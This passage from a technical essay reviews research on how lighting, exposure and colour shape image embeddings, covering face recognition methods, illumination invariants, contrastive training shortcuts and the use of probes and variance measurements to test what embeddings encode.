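Some engineers had suggested discarding the first three components, assuming they mostly captured lighting. At 45 degrees, this reduced the errors from 27 to 18 out of 65 images, so lighting was probably a large part of those components. Many errors remained, however, whereas Fisherfaces made only three on the same images. Belhumeur and colleagues warn that the first components are unlikely to contain lighting alone, so discarding them may remove information about identity.

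Fisher's discriminant depends on the labels, so it can also learn to ignore identity if the task changes. Belhumeur and colleagues tested how well each method detected glasses in 36 photographs, half of which showed people wearing them. Principal component analysis had an error rate of 52.6%, about the same as guessing, while Fisher's discriminant had 5.3%. Principal component analysis does not use the labels, so it finds the same components in a set of images whatever the task.

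These experiments were small, and the training images included several pictures of every person in the test. Belhumeur and colleagues left open whether the method would work if some people appeared under only one kind of light. The 0.6% error rate also depended on the outline of the head against a simple background, and the researchers expected much worse results with varied backgrounds or hairstyles. Engineers can apply a discriminant to modern embeddings, but they also need labels for the content that matters.

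*Quo vadis Face Recognition?* (Gross, Shi and Cohn, 2001) found smaller effects of lighting. It tested eigenfaces, a Fisher method and FaceIt, a leading commercial system, on frontal photographs from a collection of 68 people taken with 21 flashes in different positions. The three methods identified 89%, 96% and 100% of the images when the room lights were also on, but 61%, 69% and 91% when the room lights were off, partly because large areas of many faces were too dark to see.

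The training procedure may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Gross and colleagues trained the first two methods on photographs of other people under every lighting condition in the test. They also used a distance that rescales each direction by its variance, so lighting didn't get extra weight just because it varied more.

Gross and colleagues also questioned an earlier test of commercial systems, in which illumination was a significant problem. They attributed that result mainly to changes in the cameras' exposure and contrast rather than to the light on the skin. They inferred this by comparing two studies, neither of which isolated the camera's contribution. If they are right, normalising the direction of the light would solve only part of the problem in ordinary photographs.

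### The limits of illumination invariants

An encoder would avoid the problem completely if it could compute a function of the image that never changes with the lighting but still differs between objects. *In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs; extended from conference papers of 1998 and 2000) proves that no such function exists for matte objects in general, because for any two images, some matte object could have produced both under two different lights.

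A simple case uses one light directly in front of the object and another at the side. At each pixel, the brightness under the side light divided by the brightness under the front light equals the slope of the surface towards the side light. The reflectance cancels out because it is the same in both images. Now take any two pictures, such as a teapot and a face, and build an object from them:

1. Divide the brightness of the face by the brightness of the teapot at every pixel.
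2. Use each result as the slope of a surface, and add up the slopes along each row to find its height.
3. Choose the reflectance at each point so that the surface has the teapot's brightness under the front light.

The finished object looks like the teapot when lit from the front and like the face when lit from the side. A function that ignores lighting must give both pictures the same value, since both show this object. The same argument works for any pair of pictures, so the function must give every picture the same value and can't distinguish between them.

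The proof assumes distant point lights and smooth images with no completely black areas. It allows surfaces to have any shape and pattern of reflectance, and it covers almost all pairs of light directions. Chen and colleagues show how to choose the shape so that no part of the object casts a shadow on another. If light also bounces between parts of the object, the result still holds for continuous functions, which include ordinary neural encoders.

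The theorem rules out an encoder that distinguishes matte objects of every kind and is completely unaffected by lighting. An encoder that works only for faces could still be unaffected, because the object in the proof need not resemble a face. In the simple case above, that object is a ramp that slopes towards the side light at every point. The theorem also allows an encoder to be nearly unaffected by lighting on the objects it is likely to be given, and it sets no minimum for how much lighting contributes to distance. Adini and colleagues also note that an earlier theorem of this kind need not apply to systems limited to certain classes of objects.

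Chen and colleagues found that the direction of the image gradient comes close to this. The gradient at a pixel points in the direction in which brightness increases fastest. When the light moves, the gradient's size changes drastically but its direction tends to stay similar. On a flat patch with a painted edge, for example, the gradient points across the edge wherever the light is. They measured how much these directions vary in 1,280 photographs of 20 objects, such as cups and a telephone, each under 64 lights, and then used the measurements to compare faces.

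This test used 450 photographs of ten people, with one frontally lit picture of each person for reference. With the light 50 to 77 degrees off the camera's axis, the gradient method had an error rate of 1.4%. The rate for Eigenfaces was 69.3%, or 57.9% without the first three components, even with more training images. A method that modelled each face and its cast shadows made no errors. The collection was small, but statistics from ordinary objects were enough to make face comparisons much less sensitive to light. Learned features can therefore reduce the problem substantially, though they can't eliminate it for every possible object.

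### Deep face networks

The deep-network embeddings used in modern face recognition still encode lighting. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) examined how one network arranged laser-scanned faces with controlled changes of viewpoint, lighting and strength of identity. The similarity space had separate regions for men and women. Within these, images were grouped by identity, then by lighting, then by viewpoint. This nesting suggests that lighting mattered less than identity on these images, but among pictures of the same person, the nearest neighbours would tend to share the query's lighting. The controlled scans don't show what happens with badly exposed photographs.

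Varkarakis, Yao and Corcoran (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Neural Face Authentication in the Wild*, measured the effect of stronger changes in light. They tested ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network whose embeddings contain 512 numbers, on photographs of celebrities. Software changed the apparent direction of the light in one photograph of each pair. They then set a similarity threshold that only one in 10,000 pairs of different people would pass, and counted how many pairs of the same person passed it:

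- Original photographs: 99%
- Light from above: 92.5%
- Light from the right: 86%
- Light from the left: 85%
- Light from below: 72.5%

Even with light from below, most pairs of the same person were more similar than nearly all pairs of different people. With the raw pixels of Adini and colleagues, by contrast, the wrong person in the same light was always closer. Lighting could still change the result of a nearest-neighbour search. Among photographs of 10,000 strangers, about one would pass the threshold on average, while the right person's photograph would fail 27.5% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test had only about 31,000 pairs of different people, about three of which would pass.

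Varkarakis and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy on AR and Postech01, two collections of real photographs. They attribute this to the collections' narrow range of lighting, with only three and four conditions. Alternatively, the software may have made changes that a real lamp wouldn't, although they chose it because it introduced few visible faults. The results therefore suggest that ArcFace handles moderate changes of light well, but the effect of extreme real lighting is less certain.

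Brightness can also make different people look more alike to a face recognition system. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) tested ArcFace and a commercial system on pairs of photographs of different people. When both photographs were too dark or both too bright, the rate of false matches could be twice as high as for pairs with suitable brightness. The paper attributes this increase to extreme exposure, which removes details that distinguish one face from another. When the two photographs differed strongly in brightness, the rate was lower than for suitably bright pairs. A doubled rate can still be very low, such as two false matches in 10,000 pairs instead of one, so the result shows that brightness affects similarity, but not that it dominates.

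Brightness also affects the similarity scores of photographs of the same person. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for African American and Caucasian women. It measured the gap between the two groups with d′, the difference between their average scores relative to the spread of the scores. Balancing the median brightness of facial skin across the groups reduced the gap by up to 46.8%, and balancing the whole distribution of brightness reduced it by up to 57.6%. But the average scores rose only modestly, by at most 5.9% for Caucasian women and 3.7% for African American women.

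More training can make a face network less sensitive to the direction of the light. Varkarakis and colleagues continued training ArcFace on 97,850 images, which were original photographs and versions with light from the left, right, top and bottom. On photographs of people outside this training set, more than 95% of same-person pairs then passed the threshold for every direction of light, including four diagonal directions absent from the extra training. However, the same software produced the training and test lighting, so the improvement may be smaller with real lamps.

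## Why trained networks retain lighting and colour

Extra training on relit photographs made ArcFace less sensitive to the direction of the light, so a network can learn to discard much of the effect of lighting. Most encoders are not trained to do this. Ordinary training tends to produce representations in which easily computed properties account for more of the variance, and some training tasks directly reward an encoder for matching colours. Most of the direct evidence concerns colour, and extending it to lighting requires further assumptions.

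### Easy features take up more variance

Colour is easy for a network to compute. One pixel can be enough to determine the colour of a plain red object, whereas its shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found colour information even in networks with random weights. They rendered 100,000 images combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on samples of them. Linear probes on late convolutional layers of the untrained networks identified colour perfectly, shape less often, and texture least often.

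Training on one property didn't erase the others. Probes recovered colour less well from a network trained to classify shape than from an untrained one, but still more often than chance. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images where colour and shape always went together, so either one could predict the label. Probes on the trained AlexNet recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two layers, the probes recovered shape less well than before training.

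These probes show that colour was encoded, but they don't measure its share of the distance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured variance directly, starting with a task without images. A small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1 (their parity). Parity is hard because changing any one of the four inputs reverses the answer, so no single input helps predict the answer. The other 27 inputs were noise.

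The network learned to output both features perfectly, including on new data. Lampinen and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in its last internal layer each feature explained. For a feature with two values, this is essentially the variance share defined earlier. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, puts the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. Because variance grows with the square of distance, changing the easy feature moved the average embedding about three times as far as changing the hard one.

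The first two principal components separated the embeddings only by the easy feature, with one cluster for each of its two values. When the researchers kept only these components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

The network encoded and used both the easy and the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues showed this by shifting the embeddings along the direction associated with each one. A large enough shift along the easy direction reversed every answer about the easy feature and none about the hard one. A much smaller shift along the hard direction was enough to reverse every answer about the hard feature and none about the easy one. The easy feature was therefore dominant, and a nearest-neighbour search in this layer would tend to match inputs on it.

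Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs were close together in each. A network that had learned both tasks closely resembled one that had learned only the easy task. *Representation biases* reports that networks trained only on the hard task weren't particularly similar even to one another.

### Learning order and frequency

Networks usually learn easy features first, which gives those features a head start. In the parity experiment, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy feature still accounted for more.

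Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately for "first only" and "second only". These methods produce different intermediate results, which account for variance that a measurement based only on the final answer misses.

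Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted all the variance explained by any pattern of the four parity inputs. This did not close the gap when the network learned both features together, but the gap vanished when it learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance.

Features present in 50% of the training examples also took up more variance than equally difficult features present in 10%. The researchers suggest that common features affect more of the training updates, so the network learns them earlier. Some of the difference is arithmetic, because a feature that is usually absent varies less across examples, just as brightness varied less in the earlier example when nine in ten images were dark.

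Deeper networks generally had a stronger bias towards easy features, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could reverse it. With Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, moderate dropout eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Earlier in training, the easy feature dominated even after the network had learned the hard one well.

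### Colour, shape and texture in vision networks

Lampinen and colleagues also trained vision networks on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes. Some were plain convolutional networks. Others were ResNets, which have residual connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. In one task, the network had to name the colour, shape and texture of a single object. In another, it saw three objects, classified the properties of one, and reported whether the other two matched in each property. The results depended on both the network and the task:

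| Task | Network | Final pooling layer | Last layer before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Without residual connections | Strongly favoured colour | Favoured colour less strongly |
| One object | ResNet | Strongly favoured shape | Favoured shape less strongly |
| Three objects | Both kinds | Favoured colour and texture over shape | Very weak preferences |

For single objects, shape took up more variance than colour in ResNets, even though colour was the easiest property to learn and shape was the slowest. The easiest feature therefore does not always dominate. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections may favour properties that require combining information from a large area. But adding these connections to the small networks in the parity experiments did not reverse their bias.

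The ResNets' preference reversed between the single-object and three-object tasks. The three-object task had more objects and fewer classes for each property (only two), and follow-up experiments suggested that both differences may have contributed to the reversal. But in both kinds of network, simple properties took up more variance than relations between objects, at least in the pooling layer.

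Because colour is easy to compute, then, we can suspect that it takes up a lot of variance in real encoders, but we can't predict which property will dominate. The bird classifier described earlier uses a ResNet-50, so colour may or may not dominate there. The training also differed from the usual kind, because the networks had to report colour as well as shape, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to name only the category. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues (2024) on ResNets trained on ImageNet, where simpler features again tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex features still contributed.

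None of these experiments varied the lighting. Overall brightness is probably an easy feature, since it can be estimated by averaging the pixels. Light direction is harder to compute because it has to be inferred from how shading varies over a surface. The easy-feature bias therefore gives more reason to expect large effects from exposure and colour casts than from changes in light direction. That would fit the small share of variance that Aubry and Russell found for the position of the light.

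### How contrastive training can reward colour matching

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise which images belong together. CLIP does this with photographs and captions, but the method also works with photographs alone. SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is a well-known example. Each training step works as follows:

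1. Take a batch of N photographs and make two views of each by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, and randomly changing its colours and sharpness.
2. Compute an embedding h of each view with the encoder, then turn h into a shorter vector z with a small extra network called the projection head.
3. Compare each view's z with those of all the other views by cosine similarity. One of them is its partner from the same photograph, and the other 2N − 2 come from different photographs.
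4. Adjust both networks to make the partner more similar relative to the others.

After training, the engineer discards the projection head and uses h as the embedding. The quantity that training minimises for a view i with partner j is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum includes every view except i, and τ is the temperature. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner. The loss is close to zero when the partner is much more similar to i than every other view is. At a low temperature, even small differences in similarity have a large effect.

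If two views of an image differ only in how they were cropped, an encoder can often match them from colour alone. For example, a batch might contain one photograph of a beach and one of a forest, and the encoder might measure only the proportions of blue and green. Two crops of the beach might give (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), and two crops of the forest (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8). If these pairs serve directly as the z vectors, the first beach crop has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the other beach crop, and of 0.35 and 0.47 with the forest crops. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of the correct match is over 99% and the loss is about 0.007. Further training can barely reduce this loss, even though the encoder can't distinguish a beach from a swimming pool.

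A batch of thousands of photographs will contain many blue ones, so the proportions of two colours won't be enough to match crops of the same photograph. A colour histogram, which counts how many pixels have each colour value, is more distinctive. Chen and colleagues plotted pixel histograms for several crops of two photographs, and the histograms were similar within each photograph but different between the two. They conjectured that networks use colour as a shortcut for matching crops. Another of their results is consistent with this conjecture. Networks trained with only one kind of random change learned poor representations, even though they could match altered versions of the same photograph almost perfectly.

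They also varied the strength of the colour changes and measured how accurately a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings predicted ImageNet categories. Accuracy rose steadily from 59.6% with colour changes at one-eighth strength to 63.2% at full strength. With ordinary supervised training, it fell from 77.0% to 75.7% over the same range. Training on category labels already penalises an encoder that recognises only colours, so it has less need for the colour changes.

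*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) gives a more direct comparison by removing the colour changes altogether. It tested its own version of SimCLR alongside a new method, BYOL, with longer training than in the experiment on colour strength. The same kind of linear classifier had the following accuracy:

| Random changes during training | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| All the usual changes | 67.9% | 72.5% |
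| All except colour changes | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Cropping only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

Like DINO's student, BYOL's network learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, without having to distinguish the photograph from others in the batch. Recognising colours would be enough to solve SimCLR's matching task, but BYOL's network must still predict whatever else the copy's output contains. *Bootstrap your own latent* gives this as the likely reason for BYOL's smaller loss of accuracy. The shortcut therefore seems to depend strongly on the training objective, not just on the images.

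Both sets of figures are classifier accuracies, so they don't measure colour's share of the variance. The shortcut would cause a large drop in accuracy, but accuracy could also drop if an encoder lost content without colour taking its place.

### What random colour changes leave in the embedding

Colour augmentation usually changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each view at random, and sometimes turns the view grey. One crop of the beach might become orange and the other grey, so their histograms no longer match. The encoder then has to match the crops by other features, such as the line of the shore or the texture of the sand. Because the loss is lower when the two views have similar vectors, training also pushes the network to ignore the difference in colour.

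These adjustments affect a whole view at once, as a different exposure or white balance would. They don't move shadows or highlights, so they don't directly train the network to ignore the direction of the light. Even the changes used in training can remain detectable in the embedding, because the loss applies to z, the output of the projection head, whereas people normally search with h, the head's input.

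Chen and colleagues measured the difference by training small neural networks to predict from each vector what had been done to the image. They added rotation and noise to the training changes for some of these tests. The predictors had the following accuracy:

| Property to predict | Guessing | From h | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Angle of rotation | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
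| With or without added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |

The projection head removed nearly all the information about rotation and much of that about noise, but a great deal of both remained in its input, h. Whether an image was in colour was easy to predict even from the head's output, z. The predictors were non-linear, so a linear probe might recover less, but the results show that training an encoder with random colour changes doesn't guarantee that colour information disappears from the vectors used for search.

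Searching with z would remove more of the nuisance information, but a linear classifier identified ImageNet categories over 10 percentage points less accurately from z than from h. Chen and colleagues suggest that the projection head also discards useful information, such as the colour or orientation of objects. Image-text encoders, which learn from images paired with text, also retain nuisance information, and Ramos and colleagues found more camera information in them than in other encoders.

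### What colour invariance costs

Random colour changes during training alter both a photograph's colour cast and the colour of a bird's plumage. If the encoder learns to ignore both, its representations of photographs taken under different lights become more similar, but so do its representations of red and yellow birds. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, found that ignoring colour generally seemed to help with broad categories of animals but could hurt the recognition of many flowers and birds.

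The clearest evidence that such training removes information comes from their rotation test. They trained MoCo, another contrastive method, on 100 ImageNet categories, then used a linear classifier on its embeddings to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. Adding random rotation to the image changes used in MoCo's training reduced the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%. Accuracy on the object categories also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

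To avoid this loss, Xiao and colleagues gave one encoder several projection heads. They trained the first to match all views of a photograph, whatever their colour, rotation or texture. They trained the second to match only views with the same colour changes, so it had to preserve colour. Two more did the same for rotation and texture. A classifier could use features from any combination of heads.

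On photographs of 1,010 species from the iNaturalist collection, features from the first head alone gave an accuracy of 38.5%. Adding the colour-sensitive features raised it to 42.9%, while adding texture-sensitive features instead raised it to 43.0%. Some of the improvement probably came from simply having more features, so the 4.4-point gain from the colour-sensitive features probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by ignoring colour.

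Another comparison separates the two effects better. With the same random changes, ordinary MoCo reached 39.5% on these species, a version with extra heads that all ignored the changes reached 43.4%, and the version with sensitive heads reached 45.9%. Preserving colour, rotation and texture together added about 2.5 points beyond the effect of the extra heads. Ignoring colour alone may lower the score by less on average, but it could lower it by much more for species that differ mainly in colour.

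Xiao and colleagues also showed nearest neighbours for a few images. Their method's neighbours matched the original image's colour better than those from the version of MoCo trained to ignore colour. This would help someone identify a dragonfly by its colour, but could hinder someone comparing photographs of the same species taken at noon and at sunset.

### Dimensions that control cosine similarity

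Cosine similarity doesn't give every dimension equal weight. Suppose the first two numbers in an embedding identify the object, as (1, 0) for a cup or (0, 1) for a shoe, and the third is 3 for bright images and −3 for dark ones. Every embedding then has a squared length of 10, and the similarities are:

- Bright cup and dark cup: (1 + 0 − 9) / 10 = −0.8
- Bright cup and bright shoe: (0 + 0 + 9) / 10 = 0.9

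One dimension with high variance is enough to make the shoe the cup's nearest neighbour. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a single dimension can also dominate similarity in language models. The study examined the embeddings that GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions, produced for words in Wikipedia articles. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension, so the study could calculate each dimension's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the average similarity between randomly chosen words.

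A dimension with a large but constant value would make all pairs look similar without changing their order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the leading dimensions and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained. For XLNet's final layer, the figure was only 2.8% after removing one dimension. For GPT-2's final layer, it was 81.9% after removing one dimension but 23.2% after removing three. Similarities between the older Word2Vec embeddings hardly changed, with 99.8% of the variation explained after removing one dimension. The results for Euclidean distance were similar.

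When the researchers set individual dimensions to zero, the ones that contributed most to similarity were not the ones that most changed the models' word predictions. The dimensions that dominated similarity correlated strongly with punctuation and a word's position in the text, which are plausible nuisance variables when comparing word meanings. Rescaling every dimension to the same average and variance brought the similarities closer to human judgements.

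In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) explain how training can leave the scale of a dimension undetermined. They studied simple recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their vectors and adding the products. For example, a user with the vector (2, 3) and two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) give predictions of 5 and −1, and the items have a cosine similarity of 0. If the user's second number is multiplied by 10 and each item's second number is divided by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

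Training allows this freedom only under some forms of regularisation, the penalty that discourages overly large numbers. One common penalty applies only to the combined predictions, so every such rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues showed that one permitted rescaling makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. Another common penalty applies separately to the user and item vectors and gives a unique set of similarities, though not necessarily the most meaningful ones. In simulated data with 1,000 items in five known groups, the different choices produced very different patterns of similarity.

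Both results come from outside vision. Timkey and van Schijndel tested only text models, and Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear recommendation models, though they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. In principle, the rescaling argument also applies to some image encoders. Dividing one number in SimCLR's embedding h by 10 and multiplying the projection head's weights for that number by 10 leaves the head's output z unchanged, but changes the distances between the h vectors. The same is true of a supervised encoder and its classifier. Penalties on the weights may favour some scales over others, but the training task doesn't require distances between embeddings to follow semantic content.

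## Measuring what an embedding contains: probes and similarity matrices

Training doesn't determine what the distances between embeddings depend on, so researchers have to measure it. Probes test whether individual embeddings encode lighting, while comparing the distances between pairs of images can show whether lighting dominates those distances.

### Building a probe for lighting

A linear probe for the direction of light could work as follows:

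1. Photograph many scenes twice, once with a lamp on the left and once with it on the right, and label each photograph with the lamp's side.
2. Compute the embedding x of every photograph with a frozen encoder.
3. Put some of the scenes in a training set and the rest in a test set, keeping both photographs of a scene together.
4. Using the training set, find weights w and a constant b that make w·x + b positive when the lamp is on the left and negative when it is on the right.
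5. Apply the same weights to the test set and count the correct answers.

Guessing would be right half the time here. If 80% of the photographs had the lamp on the left, always answering "left" would be right 80% of the time, so the probe would have to beat 80%. For a continuous property such as exposure, the probe predicts a number, and its score is usually R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions explain.

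Most probes also penalise large weights, and the strength of the penalty can change the result. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed an untrained copy of DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. With a fixed penalty, R² was 0.33. When they chose the penalty by trying several strengths on parts of the training data, R² rose to 0.66. The untrained network's embeddings varied much less than the trained network's, so the probe needed larger weights to read them.

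### When the content reveals the lighting

Collections of ordinary photographs rarely show each scene under different lighting. Night photographs tend to show concerts and evening matches, and day photographs beaches and playgrounds, so a probe can predict the lighting from the content. In the earlier collection of stadiums and town halls, nine in ten stadium photographs were dark and nine in ten town hall photographs were bright. A probe that used only the type of building would be right 90% of the time, but it would get every bright stadium and every dark town hall wrong. Accuracy on these exceptions is therefore a useful check on whether a probe relies on the building.

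Splitting the data by scene prevents the probe from relying on features of a particular town hall that appeared in training. Splitting by photographer also prevents it from relying on one person's camera or editing style. Neither split removes the general association between building type and brightness, because the probe can still use features that stadiums, for example, have in common. A test set with equal numbers of dark and bright photographs of each building type removes that association. Another option is to mask most of the picture so that the content is hard to recognise, as Ramos and colleagues did when they probed for camera traces.

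The opposite control removes the property from the images and keeps their content. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) did this for colour in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with a usual colour, such as yellow for bananas. They trained linear probes to pick the usual colour from ten options and tested them on kinds of object that were absent from the training set. With a medium-sized DINOv2 encoder, the best layer gave an accuracy of 77.0% on colour images and 48.6% on greyscale ones. Accuracy was still 43.8% after further processing to remove simple brightness cues, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour.

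The greyscale images contained no colour, so the probe must have relied on the object or on something associated with it, such as texture. Probes tested on greyscale versions of artificially recoloured objects could recover an object's usual colour, but not the colour it had been given. A probe could likewise appear to detect lighting by recognising things that people usually photograph at night.

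### Random labels and simple baselines

A probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them.

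A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network. The network's high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about what the embeddings contain than the linear probe's.

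For lighting, the equivalent control would randomly assign each scene the label "left" or "right" and give that label to all its photographs. A probe can do well by recognising the scenes if the training and test sets share them, but with new test scenes, memorised labels don't help and accuracy should fall to 50%. Splitting by scene therefore already prevents the memorisation that this control detects.

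A control score depends on the embedding as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when an untrained language model replaced the trained one. Some embeddings make individual words easier to recognise, and therefore easier to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels may create a trivial task that is unlike real language and is best solved by pure memorisation.

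It also helps to compare the probe with one that uses only simple measurements of the image. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) probed eight frozen models for the direction from which a camera viewed two spheres. The spheres stayed at the same pixels in every image, and the training and test scenes were different. A small neural network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows was as accurate as the probes when the test cameras were near the training positions. At more distant positions, the network's average error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing, while the probes' errors stayed between 6 and 8 degrees for seven of the eight models.

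The obvious baseline for an exposure probe is average pixel brightness. A black dog lowers average brightness just as a short exposure does, so a probe that does no better than this baseline may be detecting dark pixels, whatever their cause. An untrained encoder is another useful baseline because it shows how much a probe can recover without learned features.

### Detecting edited images in six encoders

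To break the link between lighting and content, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, edited every ImageNet photograph in the same 30 ways. Some edits changed brightness, hue or saturation, and others added blur, noise, text, JPEG compression or an artistic style. The probe received the embedding of one version of a photograph and predicted which edit, if any, had been applied. Each photograph appeared once in each of the 31 versions (the original and 30 edits), so its content gave no clue to the answer.

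In a second task, the probe had to place images in ten broader groups, such as "noise" or "style transfer". The test set included 15 edits that the probe had never seen. Guessing would give 3.2% on the first task and 10% on the second. A probe with one hidden layer had the following accuracy:

| Encoder | What it learned from | Specific edit | Group of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | Matching views, filling in hidden patches and predicting noise | 98.3% | 88.1% |
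| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 97.7% | 86.8% |
| ALIGN | Images with text | 96.7% | 89.2% |
| CLIP | Images with text | 96.5% | 91.0% |
| Supervised transformer | ImageNet categories | 94.1% | 79.1% |
| SimCLR | Matching views | 93.1% | 87.3% |

All six encoders therefore preserved a great deal of information about the edits. These figures are for a non-linear probe, but a linear probe still identified 88.2% of the specific edits from SimCLR's embedding. It identified only 72.2% from the output of SimCLR's projection head, which fits the earlier finding that the head discards much of this information.

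The probe's errors on SimCLR embeddings came mostly from changes in hue, brightness and saturation. When the edit shifted the hue by 64 degrees on the colour wheel, the probe labelled 45% of the images as unaltered. This is further evidence that training with random colour changes removes some colour information from the embedding. SimCLR's training also includes random blur, but it did not remove information about blur to the same extent.

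The edits were strong enough that the researchers expected trained people to identify all of them. One brightening edit, for example, added 96 to every pixel's lightness on a scale of 0 to 255. The results are therefore weak evidence about small differences in exposure. None of the edits moved the light source, so the study didn't test whether the encoders preserve the direction of light. It also had no random-label controls or untrained encoders, which Rashtchian and colleagues suggest as further work.

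A single small network could identify both the edit and the object. With CLIP embeddings, a network trained for both tasks identified 95.5% of the edits and predicted the correct ImageNet category for 84.4% of the unedited images, compared with 84.6% for a network trained only on categories. As in the earlier two-axis example, a trained classifier could ignore the nuisance information when predicting the category.

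### Colour and low light in DINOv3

Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3 on drawings of a single smiling face, in which 15 properties varied. Linear probes predicted the brightness and saturation of the skin with a correlation of at least 0.97, and its hue with a correlation of 0.93. Correlations for eye colour were lower, between 0.82 and 0.91. Probes on an untrained copy of the network did as well on skin colour but failed on eye colour. Training therefore mattered for small details but not for the colour of a large area. All these colours were part of the drawing, so the test doesn't show how DINOv3 represents lighting.

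*PixIE* (2026), a study of how to brighten dark photographs, made a more direct comparison by measuring how similar an encoder's features were for a clean image and a degraded low-light version of it. In the deepest layer tested, DINOv3's features changed less than those of the other encoders. That suggests some resistance to low light, but *PixIE* warns that cosine similarities from different encoders aren't directly comparable. Even a small change can also alter the nearest neighbours if images of different objects have similar features.

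### Accurate probes of directions that hardly affect distance

When a probe detects an edit, it shows that the edit changes the embedding, but not that the change is large. In the earlier example with two cameras, a probe identified the camera every time, although changing the camera moved the embedding by a squared distance of only 0.01, compared with 0.36 for changing the class. A probe can give a small difference a large weight, whereas Euclidean distance weights every coordinate of the embedding equally.

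Kutluozen and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Suppose an embedding stores k uncorrelated properties, each with a variance of 1, in k of its numbers. Its other M numbers each have a variance of s² and are uncorrelated with the properties. A linear probe can recover all k properties exactly, but their share of the total variance is

share = k / (k + s²M)

If a lighting property takes up one of the 768 numbers in an embedding, and each number has a variance of 1, the property would account for 1/768, or about 0.13%, of the average squared distance between two random images. This is true even if a probe predicts the property without error.

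Real encoders also show a large gap between probe scores and variance shares. On rendered scenes that varied in properties such as colour and scale, a probe predicted these properties from DINOv3 embeddings with an R² of 0.96. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead predicted the embeddings from the properties, the properties explained only 11% of the embeddings' variance. For an untrained copy of the network, the probe's R² was also 0.96, but the properties explained 67% of the variance.

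A probe's accuracy in predicting a variable and the share of variance that the variable explains can move in opposite directions. In drawn scenes of people and animals, the R² for predicting their positions rose from 0.855 in the smallest DINOv3 encoder tested to 0.914 in the largest, while the share of variance that the positions explained fell from 25.7% to 16.9%. Ding likewise found two models with especially accurate probes for viewing direction, although viewing direction did not explain an especially large share of the variance in either.

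The reversed regression also has a weakness, because it counts only effects that are linear in the numbers chosen to represent each property. Hue, for example, can be represented as a position on a circle or as a number from 0 to 1. When Kutluozen and colleagues changed how they represented such properties in the rendered scenes, the untrained network went from scoring well above DINOv3 to scoring slightly below it. Aubry and Russell's method avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that the embeddings for different values of a property lie along a line.

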